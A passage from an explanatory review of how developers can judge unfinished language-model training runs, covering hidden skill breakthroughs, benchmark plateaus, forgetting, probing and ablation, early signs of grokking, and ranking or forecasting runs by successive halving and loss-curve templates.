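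Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others. That is plausible, but differences in frequency could produce the same order. In the solvable model of rare skills, when each skill appears depends on how common it is and not on any other skill.

A language model's total loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns each skill suddenly. If it learns 100 skills one after another at even intervals, and each lowers the loss by 0.01 nats, the loss falls by 1 nat in an almost straight line. If each skill lowers the loss by less than the one before, the curve flattens and begins to look like a plateau.

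Kangaslahti and colleagues developed a method for finding these hidden breakthroughs without deciding in advance which skills to look for. They track the loss on each example separately. Because one example may require several skills, they also divide its loss among directions in the space of the network's weights. To add two three-digit numbers, for instance, a network may have to add the digits in a column and carry a 1 from the previous column.

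The directions are those in which the loss curves most strongly at each checkpoint. For an example x and a direction b, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately

(slope of the loss on x along b) × (movement of the weights along b),

plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes over the run gives one curve for each combination of example and direction. An algorithm then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

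Kangaslahti and colleagues studied a model that was learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the examples by their ordinary loss curves, the groups corresponded to digit positions. When they grouped them by direction, they also found the skill of carrying. They also report interpretable groups in English text.

A breakthrough counts as hidden if its average start across the group comes after the total loss has flattened. The formula places the start where the curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a point, even one that changes gradually, so the start point alone doesn't show that the skill appeared abruptly. The method also uses checkpoints from the whole run to choose its directions. It can help explain how a finished model developed, but a developer at an early checkpoint can't use it to predict which breakthroughs are still to come.

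### When benchmark scores flatten

The best evidence against large late gains comes from ZGCM-1, an open model with 7.4 billion parameters. The report *ZGCM-1* (2026) gives scores for 54 checkpoints over 4.19 trillion tokens. The learning rate was constant during this stage, so learning-rate decay cannot have caused the late gains. The table shows averages over groups of five neighbouring checkpoints, in percent. The last column gives the gain from the second group to the third, a span of about 1.7 trillion tokens when counted to the end of the stage.

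| Benchmark | What it tests | Around 1.0 trillion tokens | Around 2.5 trillion | Last five checkpoints | Late gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 38.64 | 57.12 | 59.09 | 1.97 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 48.32 | 56.94 | 59.52 | 2.58 |
| WinoGrande | Ambiguous references | 65.98 | 66.14 | 68.98 | 2.84 |
| CSQA | Common sense | 57.70 | 64.26 | 67.87 | 3.61 |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations | 42.75 | 52.69 | 57.15 | 4.46 |
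| PIQA | Everyday physics | 64.78 | 69.78 | 74.89 | 5.11 |
| Minerva Math | Harder mathematics | 20.40 | 32.80 | 38.40 | 5.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 56.07 | 69.74 | 75.90 | 6.16 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 60.80 | 72.40 | 78.80 | 6.40 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 28.29 | 36.46 | 43.54 | 7.08 |
| GSM-Symbolic | Varied school mathematics | 25.60 | 49.20 | 64.00 | 14.80 |

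Scores on three benchmarks rose by only two to three points in the last part of training. By 2.5 trillion tokens, 92% of the total improvement in the MMLU score had already occurred, so an evaluator could have judged the finished model's general knowledge quite well from that checkpoint. But the median gain across the 11 benchmarks in the last part of training was 5.1 points, and the programming score rose by 7. The largest gain, on GSM-Symbolic, is uncertain because the developers used only 50 questions from that benchmark.

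The model's WinoGrande score hardly changed between 1.0 and 2.5 trillion tokens, then rose 2.84 points after that. An evaluator might have decided at 2.5 trillion tokens that the model had finished learning the skill WinoGrande tests. But the late rise may be noise, since the test had at most 200 questions and the gain amounts to about six questions at most.

A model can learn a skill late in training while its average score barely changes. The developers' version of MMLU has 25 four-option questions from each of 57 subjects. If the model went from guessing to a perfect score in one subject, its overall score would rise by only 1.3 points. The whole late gain could come from two such jumps or from a slight improvement in every subject, and the average alone is not enough to tell which.

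Separate scores for each subject would reveal a jump from guessing to mastery. They would be less useful for detecting smaller changes, because each question would be worth four points. No breakdown of these benchmarks could reveal a skill that none of their questions require.

The flattening also did not prove that the network had reached its limit. In the next stage, the developers trained it on 600 billion tokens with more reasoning and instruction data. They briefly fine-tuned and tested checkpoints from before and after this stage. Scores rose from 43% to 74% on HumanEval+, a stricter programming test, and from 36% to 74% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The cause of the rise is uncertain because the learning rate changed along with the data, and the last checkpoint received three passes of fine-tuning instead of two.

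### Skills that appear and then fade

All 11 of ZGCM-1's benchmark scores were higher at the end of general pretraining than at the start. Drops in score are more common on narrower tests. In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) tracked the 67 tests that make up BLiMP in six Pythia models and four much smaller models of their own.

They classified the learning curves by shape, partly by eye. About 22% of the curves for Pythia and 27% of those for the smaller models were ill-behaved, meaning performance declined after early success or never settled. The share was 15% to 20% in the larger Pythia models. The average for a group of tests often looked smooth because it combined curves that moved in different directions.

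Some of these declines may not be a loss of grammatical knowledge. In smaller models, the curves for two tests of the same phenomenon were sometimes almost mirror images. Suppose the singular verb is always right in one test and the plural verb is always right in the other. If a model that doesn't yet understand agreement shifts its general preference towards plural verbs, it will get worse on the first test and improve on the second. An evaluator should therefore check both tests before concluding that the model has forgotten something.

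Chang and colleagues measured how much models forgot each token by adding up the rises in the token's smoothed surprisal curve. Forgetting was greater for rare tokens and for tokens that were unlikely given the four before them. Together, these two properties explained about 23% of the variation in forgetting.

Forgetting was often temporary. Chang and colleagues found 269 examples with heavy forgetting but very low surprisal at the end of training. In 92% of them, surprisal had suddenly risen by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. A rise of that size means the probability of the right token fell to less than a fifth of its earlier value. Evaluating a checkpoint from such a period would underestimate the finished model.

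A model's surprisal can rise on some words even as its predictions improve overall. Early in training, a model may give "the" a 4% probability everywhere, including in places where it almost never belongs. Later it learns to lower that probability to 0.1% in those places. When an unusual text does use "the" there, the model's surprisal is higher than before.

A model can also lose a problem-solving strategy it learned earlier in training. A transformer can often pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, or it can rely on information stored in its weights during training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on artificial data for which both strategies gave correct answers. Across a range of model sizes and datasets, in-context learning often appeared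 first and then disappeared as the models came to rely on their weights.

The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal the change. The later model would have seemed at least as good as an earlier checkpoint on familiar questions, but it would have been worse on a new task that it could solve only from the examples in the prompt. Extra training can therefore remove an ability that a developer wants to keep, even when it improves the measure the developer is watching.

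Language models may be less prone to this loss, because much of the information that helps to predict natural text appears only in the context. For example, a model cannot have stored the name of a character whom a new story introduced a page earlier. Liu and colleagues designed their tasks so that a model could solve them by in-context learning, and in Cheng and colleagues' runs the average score on 17 of these tasks rose throughout the 100 billion tokens of training. This is evidence against a general loss in small models over this period, but the average could have risen even if scores on a few tasks fell.

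## Measurements inside the network before its output changes

Test scores measure only what a model can already do with its output. A network may have learned parts of a skill before the skill appears in its output, and researchers have found such parts inside both small networks and language models. Finding them can show that a checkpoint that still fails at a skill has made progress on it, but is much less useful for predicting when the skill will appear.

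### Reading a feature with a probe

A probe is often a weighted sum of a layer's activity. To detect plural subjects, a researcher records the layer's activity at one word as a list of numbers, h, and chooses weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. The network's own weights stay fixed. The test sentences should contain nouns that were not used to fit the probe, because it could otherwise succeed by memorising which nouns are plural.

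A high score may still come from the probe rather than the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends also fitting the same kind of probe to random labels. If the probe scores 97% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, it can fit almost anything, so the 97% is weak evidence about the network.

Comparison with an untrained network can show how much of a probe's accuracy does not come from training, which a test with shuffled labels can miss. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers planted a signal inside a 32-billion-parameter language model and asked the model where the signal was. Before any training, a probe found the location in 37.2% of cases, against 11.3% with shuffled labels. The shuffled-label test alone would have suggested that the untrained network had learned something. After 8.4 billion tokens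 of training, the probe was correct in 98.3% of cases, while the model's own answers were still at chance (11.1%). In the released base model, the probe was correct in 99.1% of cases and the model's answers in 89.6%.

A low probe score doesn't prove that the information is missing. It may be in another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out. A more flexible probe might find it, but such a probe can also compute a feature that the network hasn't computed. For example, it could compute the parity of four bits even if the network had only copied the bits.

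### Removing a feature

Ablation tests whether the network uses what a probe can read. A common method changes the activity h as little as possible while making the probe's output zero:

h* = h − ((w·h + b)/‖w‖²) w

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and h = (3, 4), the probe's output is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. Since ‖w‖² is 25, the researcher subtracts 20/25 = 0.8 times w from h, which leaves (0.6, 0.8). The probe's output is now zero, so it favours neither answer. The researcher runs the remaining layers on the altered activity and measures the loss, then repeats this with random directions for comparison, because almost any disturbance raises the loss somewhat.

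If removing the probe's direction raises the loss much more than removing a random direction, the network was using some information along the probe's direction. That information may not have been the feature itself, since one direction can carry several kinds of information.

Barez and colleagues also describe activation patching, which swaps information instead of deleting it. A researcher could take the part of the activity that the probe reads in "The keys to the cabinet" and insert it while the model processes "The key to the cabinet". If the model then gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the patched activity contains information about number that the model uses.

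### Readable features without influence

A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to how the network reaches its answer. The activity may contain information from earlier layers that later layers don't use. The probe may also be detecting something that correlates with the feature, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tests for such a gap at eight checkpoints in each of six Pythia models. From step 1,000 onwards, probes could recover the variable that determined the right answer almost perfectly in every model. Xun then tested whether shifting the model's internal activity along the probe's direction changed the answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, this had no clear effect compared with shifts in random directions. It made answers worse in four combinations, all at early checkpoints, and better in one. Chance alone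 would put about two of the 48 outside the range Xun used to identify a clear effect.

The models may still have used the variable. The largest model's own output scores went from barely distinguishing right from wrong answers to distinguishing them well, so it must have been using relevant information somewhere. A direction that works well for reading a variable may work poorly for changing it. The earliest checkpoint was step 1,000, so we can't tell how much a probe could have read from the untrained models. A partial replication on another model family gave similar but weaker results.

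### Features that form while the loss is flat

The parts of a skill are easiest to look for when a textbook algorithm lists them. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* studied transformers trained on ten such tasks, including binary addition, binary multiplication and finding the shortest path through a graph (a set of points joined by links). The researchers probed the networks for the intermediate results that standard algorithms produce, such as the carry in addition. The networks saw each training example at most once, so they did not first memorise the data as networks do in grokking.

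In six tasks, the loss had clear slow and then fast phases as training computation grew. During the slow phase, the loss was nearly flat in four of these tasks and fell gradually in multiplication and breadth-first search, which visits the points of a graph in order of their distance from the start. The four tasks outside this group of six all involve graphs, and they also showed two phases when the researchers fixed the model's size.

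Probes could read some of the intermediate results during the slow phase. The paper calls these results "quiet features" and uses "loud features" for those that appear in the fast phase. Most of the evidence comes from comparing separate networks trained with different amounts of computation, but quiet features also appeared before the drop in loss within single training runs.

In binary addition, a network can learn the carry before this feature lowers the loss. Each digit of the sum is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1 among the carry and the two digits in that column. Because this is a parity task, a network that has the carry but cannot yet combine it with both digits does no better than guessing.

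The researchers then removed features from trained networks. The table gives the test loss in nats.

| Task | Feature removed | Nothing removed | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.046 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Addition, 16 bits | Digit of first number | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
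| Addition, 32 bits | Digit of first number | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.789 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Addition, 64 bits | Digit of first number | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue of points to visit | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

Removing the carry direction in 16-bit addition multiplied the loss by about 40 million, so the network was using that direction. But the loss rose only to 0.031, which corresponds to a typical probability of 97% for the right digit. A network that predicted every carry at chance would have a loss close to 0.69. Therefore, either most of the information about the carry survived the ablation, or later layers recomputed it from the digits.

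Removing the digit of the first number had no effect in 16-bit addition and a small effect in 64-bit addition. In 32-bit addition, it did more damage than removing the carry, and the network did worse than if it had guessed each digit at random. Every network needs this digit to add, so the 16-bit network could probably still get it another way. The differences between these results also suggest that networks trained on almost the same task can organise it differently.

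These ablations are of limited use for judging checkpoints because the networks had already mastered addition. Removing the carry shows that a finished network relies on it, but not that the carry had any effect during the slow phase or that learning it made the fast phase start sooner.

Many quiet features also became harder to read again in networks trained with the most computation. The paper suggests that these networks may have switched to representing the task in other ways, but does not test this. A fall in a probe's score between two checkpoints is therefore not a reliable sign that a skill is getting worse.

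The order in which features appear is also an imperfect guide to what comes next. Some pairs of intermediate results appeared at about the same time, even though one depends on the other in the textbook algorithms. A developer who has found one part of a skill therefore cannot assume that the next part in the algorithm will appear separately later.

### Early signs of grokking

To forecast when a network will learn a skill, a developer would need an internal sign that appears at a predictable interval beforehand. Researchers have looked for one mainly in grokking, where the skill appears suddenly after a long delay.

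Barez and colleagues' survey recounts the best-known attempt to measure learning inside a network before its output changes, made by Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2023. Nanda's team analysed a small transformer that had learned modular addition and found that it used trigonometric identities. From this they built progress measures, numbers that track how far a mechanism has formed. When they applied the measures to earlier checkpoints, they found that the general solution had grown gradually while test accuracy was flat. Test accuracy rose sharply when that solution took over, and the network then removed the parts it had used for memorising. But the team could build the measures only because they had a finished network to analyse.

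Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, tested a measure that requires knowing the task's structure but not the finished solution. The measure is the share of hidden units whose activity follows the same underlying pattern, corrected for chance. Sivasankar counted a network as synchronised when this share reached 0.5.

The pattern is visible only when the answers are listed in the right order. For example, the successive powers of 3 leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 after division by 7. Multiplying by 3 and taking the remainder moves one place forward in this list, so multiplication becomes addition of positions. A regular wave along this list looks scrambled when the answers are in numerical order.

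Sivasankar trained 60 networks to multiply numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, 97 or 113. When measured with the answers in the right order, 49 of them synchronised before they generalised and stayed synchronised for at least 500 steps. Only two did when the answers were in numerical order, so someone using that order would have concluded that nothing was forming inside the other 58.

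When a network synchronised was a poor guide to when it would generalise. Across all the tasks in the study, the rank correlation between the two times was only 0.18, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the rank of the other. Synchronising before generalising is also weak evidence that a general solution has formed. Memorising the training data came before generalisation in all 179 runs that generalised, by a longer interval on average than synchronisation did, and memorisation is not a sign of a general solution. Sivasankar withdrew the claims in an earlier version of the paper that synchronisation causes and predicts grokking.

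A more successful approach starts from the task. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026), a network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must give the result of applying both. All 20 ordinary runs had memorised their training pairs by step 400, but they took a median of 64,050 steps to reach 95% accuracy on new pairs.

The network represents each rearrangement as a combination of 120 input dimensions. Jeong and colleagues used the symmetry of the task to calculate, before training, a target subspace of only 16 dimensions that would be enough to solve it. When they confined the network to this subspace, the median time to reach 95% fell from 64,050 steps to 150, and the network generalised before it had fitted its training pairs. When they confined it to a random subspace of the same size, it reached only 14% accuracy on its training pairs.

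Ordinary networks also moved towards the target subspace on their own. About 13% of a new network's representation lies there by chance. The median rose to 54.5% at the first measurement after a run had generalised, and to 90.5% at the end of training. To check whether this movement mattered, Jeong and colleagues paused runs at step 5,000 and rotated their representations. Rotating them towards the target made the runs generalise 2.4 times as fast, compared with 1.1 times for an equally large rotation in a random direction.

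The same theory can identify networks that will never learn the task. Every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes to produce it. A network that receives only this property of its two inputs can work out whether the result is even or odd, which leaves 60 equally likely answers. Its accuracy over all pairs can't exceed 1 in 60, however long it trains. In tests, the accuracy of 163 restricted networks closely matched such limits.

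Knowing the target subspace still isn't enough to predict how long an individual run will take. Jeong and colleagues fitted a formula that relates the delay to how much of the representation starts in that subspace. For ordinary training, it predicted 63,158 steps, within 1.4% of the observed median. But ordinary runs all start with about 13% of the representation in the subspace, and they took from 27,600 to 160,500 steps, so the formula leaves most of this variation unexplained.

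This helps to reconcile the two studies, since a large, deliberate change in a network's representation can shorten the delay a great deal even if the small differences that arise naturally between runs barely predict it. The studies also measured different things in different networks, so they don't test the same sign. Both rely on tasks whose structure mathematicians already understand. Jeong and colleagues note that their target is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure, which include most of what a language model learns.

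### Internal features over a language model's training

Nobody can calculate in advance which internal features a network trained on language should have, so researchers use algorithms that describe its activity as a sum of a few recurring patterns from a large dictionary. If they build a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, they have to work out which patterns correspond across checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues avoided this in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) by fitting a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, to 32 checkpoints of a Pythia model at once.

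A crosscoder gives each internal feature one strength per input, shared by all the checkpoints, and a separate vector for each checkpoint. The length of that vector shows how strongly the feature is present at that point in training. Ge and colleagues checked this with probes, which made fewer errors on a feature when its vector was longer.

Most of the features that training created began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Those that respond to the previous word formed mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help continue a sequence seen earlier in the text formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 features that a language model had rated for complexity, more complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31. Complexity therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing, which is too little to predict when a particular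 feature will peak.

Once formed, most features appeared in more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. The checkpoints are unevenly spaced, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would appear in only 21 of them, or 66%. Most features therefore lasted for nearly the whole run.

A network can keep an ability while the features that produce it change. Ge and colleagues studied the choice of verb form in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the phrase between the noun and the verb and where that phrase ends. Three of the later features each contributed most to the right answer at different points in training. Removing a few dozen features disrupted performance on the simple tasks tested, so the network was using them.

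A model's features can keep developing after its test score levels off. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes features in Pythia that first responded to particular word pieces and later to whole groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs. This development continued after accuracy had stopped rising. It doesn't show that the score would have risen again with more training.

Stecher and colleagues distinguished which words activate an internal feature from how the feature then affects the rest of the network. For the 51 long-lived features in their smaller Pythia model, the activating words were largely settled by step 1,000, while the effects took most of the run to settle. Replacing these features' directions in the finished model with their directions from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the features completely. Part of this increase may come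 from the study's method, which built a separate dictionary at each checkpoint. Still, a feature that already responds to the right words may be far from having its final effect.

The selection rule helps explain why most of the 51 long-lived features formed early. A feature counted as long-lived only if it was stable at four or more of six checkpoints. The third checkpoint was at step 40,000, so any feature that formed later could not qualify. We therefore can't tell from this group how many important features form late.

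### Recalling facts by their order

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026), a study of simple fact recall, shows that the first sign of a mechanism and its final form can be far apart. Zhou gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and then asked what one of the people eats. Fully trained models represented the question by the position of the relevant fact in the list, not by the person's name. When Zhou added the difference between "first fact" and "second fact" to a model's activity on a new list, the model often answered with the second fact.

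Zhou traced this through ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. After 5 billion tokens, switching the question from Alice to Bob changed the activity in the same way whichever fact came first, so the model was still representing the name. By 42 billion tokens, reversing the facts largely reversed the change, so the model was now mainly representing position. At that point, it answered only half the questions correctly.

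The arrangement across layers took far longer to reach its final form. In the released model, the middle layers represent the fact's position in a form that works for any list, later layers link it to the particular list, and the last layers represent the answer. All three representations first appeared together after 839 billion tokens, but only the released model had them in an unbroken sequence. That model had also been through a further stage of training, so the late change may not be due only to longer training.

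A developer who tracked only layer 16 might have wrongly concluded that the ability was fading. In that layer, the added difference worked best after 210 billion tokens, when it produced the intended answer in 50.1% of cases. It then became less effective as the stages moved to other layers.

### Using these measurements on an unfinished model

Internal measurements can help explain why a checkpoint fails a test. One possible cause is the output layer, which turns the network's final activity into a score for each word. He and colleagues found that Pythia's activity showed whether the subject was singular or plural long before the model chose the right verb. They also passed the activity of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 1,000 through two output layers. For "The keys to the cabinet", the output layer from that step led to "is", while the one from the end of training led to "are".

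He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the output layer learned. When it learned faster, the model's answers came to reflect its internal activity sooner, and the final loss hardly changed. An early test could therefore make one training method look better than another only because its output layer developed sooner. They trained each model only once. The main reorganisation of Pythia's output layer also happened in about the first 1% of training, so a slow output layer is a less plausible explanation for a failure halfway through a run.

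A developer cannot use a later model's output layer before that model has been trained. Nanda and colleagues' progress measures have the same limitation, as do the crosscoders, which use checkpoints from the whole run. A probe needs only the current checkpoint. If it clearly beats the same probe on an untrained network while the model's answers are still at chance, the model has some of the information it needs and is failing partly because of how it uses that information. But the developer has to know which feature to look for, and the probe's score doesn't predict when the answers will improve.

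The result on long-lived features comes closest to a real forecast. Using only the words that activated each feature at step 1,000, Stecher and colleagues ranked a future long-lived feature above another feature in about four out of five comparisons. However, they fitted and tested this method on features of the same models, whose later development they already knew. The method also predicts only which internal features will last, not which skills the model will acquire.

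Some evidence suggests that an early internal structure can delay or enable a skill. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that learned to fill in missing words. Attention patterns that followed the grammar of a sentence formed before the model's score on a grammar test rose, and suppressing those patterns delayed the rise. But they found that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers already knew which skill had appeared when they searched earlier checkpoints for signs of it. In a fair test, researchers would choose the sign and predict the date of the skill's appearance while training was still under way, and would count how often the sign appeared without the skill.

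## Ranking and forecasting unfinished training runs

Researchers usually look for early signs of learning in finished runs, but developers have to judge runs in progress because they can't afford to finish every run they start. According to *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on a 30-billion-parameter language model, a full pretraining run takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one processor), and most projects can afford only one. Smaller jobs also take many GPU-hours. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used 2,809 GPU-hours to try 17 combinations of two settings in a late stage of training a 14-billion-parameter model.

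Sometimes a developer only needs to rank several unfinished runs to decide which to continue. At other times, the developer needs to estimate how good the finished model will be. Both methods are meant to save computing power, whereas developers use early stopping mainly to prevent overfitting.

### Successive halving

Successive halving is a common way to choose between runs. The developer starts many runs with different settings, trains each one briefly, drops the worse half and trains the rest for longer, repeating this until one is left. Training eight runs for eight epochs each would take 64 epochs in total. Halving the group after epochs 1, 2 and 4 reduces the total to 20.

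The method works well if the runs that lead early also lead at the end. Suppose a developer has four runs, which would reach these accuracies if they all continued:

| Run | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 66% | 70% |
| B | 55% | 64% | 72% |
| C | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| D | 40% | 45% | 50% |

The developer drops C and D after one epoch and B after two. Run A finishes at 70%, and the four runs use 8 epochs in total instead of 16, but C would have reached 80%. C's curve rises throughout and shows no sign of a problem. Its settings might suit features that take longer to learn. Making the first cut at the second epoch would not have saved C.

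The median stopping rule has the same weakness. It ends a run if its score is below the median of earlier runs at the same point in training. If A, B and D had run before C, their median score after one epoch would have been 55%, and the rule would have stopped C. Hyperband repeats successive halving with different starting budgets, so some runs get more training before the first cut. This gives slow starters a better chance but saves less compute.

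### When learning curves cross

*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured how much crossing curves harm successive halving. Its database covers 28 standard learning methods on 265 mostly small, tabular datasets. About 14% of the curves were ill-behaved, meaning that error rose at some point as the training data grew, or that improvement did not slow down in the usual way. This was almost twice earlier estimates.

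Two curves can cross even if both improve steadily, as A's and C's do, so the 14% doesn't measure how often curves cross. To test the effect of crossing, Yan and colleagues picked five methods whose curves often cross and five whose curves rarely do, and ran successive halving on each group. Halving almost always chose the best or second-best method in the group whose curves rarely cross. In the other group, it missed both in about 80% of cases when the first comparison came after only 16 training examples. That is worse than choosing one of the five at random, which would miss both 60% of the time. The gap between the two groups narrowed when the first comparison came at 59 examples.

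The 80% figure is close to a worst case, since the researchers chose that group for its crossing curves. The curves also show error against the amount of training data, with a newly trained model at each point, so they don't show how often the curves of neural networks cross during training. Some of the odd shapes came from very small batches. The neural networks in the database often had a peak in error at data sizes that left only one or a few examples in the last batch of each epoch. Rescaling the inputs removed these peaks.

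### Early rankings that mostly hold

Early rankings were more reliable in the study by Mahadik and colleagues. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. They varied the learning rate and β, which affects how closely the model stays to its starting point. For each of five model sizes, they compared 10 to 18 combinations of these two settings by average score on eleven benchmarks.

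After 600 of about 2,031 steps, the rank correlation between the runs' current and final order was 0.85 to 0.90 for the three smaller models, 0.76 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.63 for the 14-billion-parameter model. With no ties, a correlation of 0.90 means that roughly 86% of pairs of runs are in their final order, and 0.63 means roughly 72%. The ranking for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was already very stable at the first checkpoint (step 200), while the largest model's ranking settled more gradually.

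A short run of the model itself could also be a better guide than a finished run of a smaller one. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the run that was ahead at step 600 also finished best. The best settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter model were the worst for the 4-billion one, among the nine combinations that the researchers tried at both sizes.

These results don't justify a fixed cut-off point. With different preference data, the chat-benchmark ranking of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's runs had a correlation with their final ranking of only 0.08 at about 20% of training, and 0.72 at about 30%. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the run that finished best first took the lead at step 1,400. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the final differences may be due to chance.

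A stable average can hide disagreement between individual skills. For the 14-billion-parameter model, seven benchmarks tested fixed capabilities such as mathematics and science, and their rankings of the runs had an average correlation of −0.10 with one another. The best run for one of these skills was therefore often a poor choice for another. A developer who cares about mathematics should rank the runs by their mathematics scores, but the high correlations for the overall average don't show how early in training that ranking would settle.

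In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) predicted each run's outcome without comparing it with other runs in progress. They trained small image classifiers 23,788 times, for up to 15 epochs, with different settings. They gave a standard prediction method each run's settings and its measurements from the first five epochs, including the loss, the training accuracy, how consistent the gradients were and how fast the weights grew. On settings held back for testing, the predictions explained 92% to 99% of the variation in final test accuracy. Predictions that used the gradient and weight measurements were better in every setting than those that used only the loss and accuracy curves, though sometimes only negligibly.

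Such high figures are easier to reach when the runs differ widely. If final accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a method that explains 95% of the variation still has a typical error of about 4.5 points. That is accurate enough to spot a failing run, but not to choose between two good ones. Test accuracy is also an average, so a large late gain on one class of images could change it by less than the typical error.

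The runs were also too short to include a second descent like the one Nakkiran and colleagues found over thousands of epochs, and five epochs was already a third of the full run. Naik and colleagues deliberately included many settings near the boundary between success and failure, so their error rates may not apply to an ordinary search. They recommend using the predictions to help people allocate computing power, not to stop runs automatically.

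### Forecasting the final loss

Researchers can sometimes extrapolate a language model's final loss from an unfinished run. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, divided each model's loss curve by its final value and plotted the result against the share of training completed. Under the right conditions, the curves for models of different sizes were nearly identical.

The models had to have the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens per parameter, and the same value of

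τ = B / (ηλD).

Here B is the batch size in tokens, η the peak learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay and D the total number of training tokens. τ is roughly the share of the run over which the optimizer averages its updates. If τ is 0.1, the weights mainly reflect the last tenth of the updates.

A finished run of a small model can then serve as a template for a larger one. If the small model's loss halfway through was 1.10 times its final loss, and the large model's loss halfway through is 2.42, the large model's forecast final loss is 2.42/1.10 = 2.20. Comparing a run with the template can also reveal faults. A numerical error caused one of the researchers' models, with 1.8 billion parameters, to depart from the shared curve well before its loss visibly started to rise.

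This method predicts an average over all tokens, so an accurate forecast may not show whether the model will learn a particular skill. In the example, a 1% error in the forecast would be 0.022 nats, and learning a rarely needed skill may change the average by far less.

### The effect of learning-rate decay

A checkpoint from the middle of a run may also score poorly because the learning rate is still high. Each batch is a random sample of the data, so every step moves the weights partly in a useful direction and partly at random. A high learning rate makes these steps large, which keeps the weights bouncing around good values until the rate falls and they can settle. A network can therefore have learned a feature but not yet use it reliably.

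In a simplified model that Bergsma and colleagues analysed, the extra loss from this noise eventually settles at a level proportional to the learning rate. Suppose a checkpoint has a loss of 2.50, of which 0.20 comes from noise. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would eventually reduce the noise's share to 0.02 and the total loss to 2.32, even if the network learned nothing new.

Overlooking this effect led to poor advice about how to train language models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues argued that an influential earlier study had treated the loss partway through a long run as if it were the final loss of a shorter run. A shorter run would have finished decaying its learning rate by then and reached a lower loss. The mistake made training on less data look worse than it was, and helped persuade developers to build larger models without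 increasing the training data enough. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the decay to the length of each run and concluded that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of computing power.

Learning-rate decay can also change the order of runs. Bergsma and colleagues found that when the learning rate falls to zero, a smaller τ shifts more of the improvement towards the end of training. A higher peak learning rate makes τ smaller. Suppose run A has a loss of 2.60 halfway through training and run B, with a higher learning rate, has a loss of 2.65. Successive halving would drop B. But if, according to the templates, the loss at this point is normally 1.10 times its final value with A's settings and 1.15 times with B's, the forecast final losses are 2.36 for A and 2.30 for B. The researchers propose comparing forecasts like these, rather than current losses, to decide which runs to stop early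 when tuning settings.

A developer without a template can copy the checkpoint, train the copy briefly while lowering its learning rate to zero, and test it while the main run continues. Averaging the weights of several neighbouring checkpoints takes less compute and can cancel out some of the noise. If a skill appears after either correction, the noise was probably hiding it, although the short decay run also adds a little training. If the skill does not appear, the model may still learn it during the rest of the run.

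### Early leads in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts problems and training makes the kinds of answer that earn a reward more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that methods that look better after a little training can end up worse. They described progress with an S-shaped curve:

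R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount of computation C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the computation at which R has made half of its total gain, and B (not the batch size) sets how steep the curve is. A method can therefore have a high ceiling but approach it slowly.

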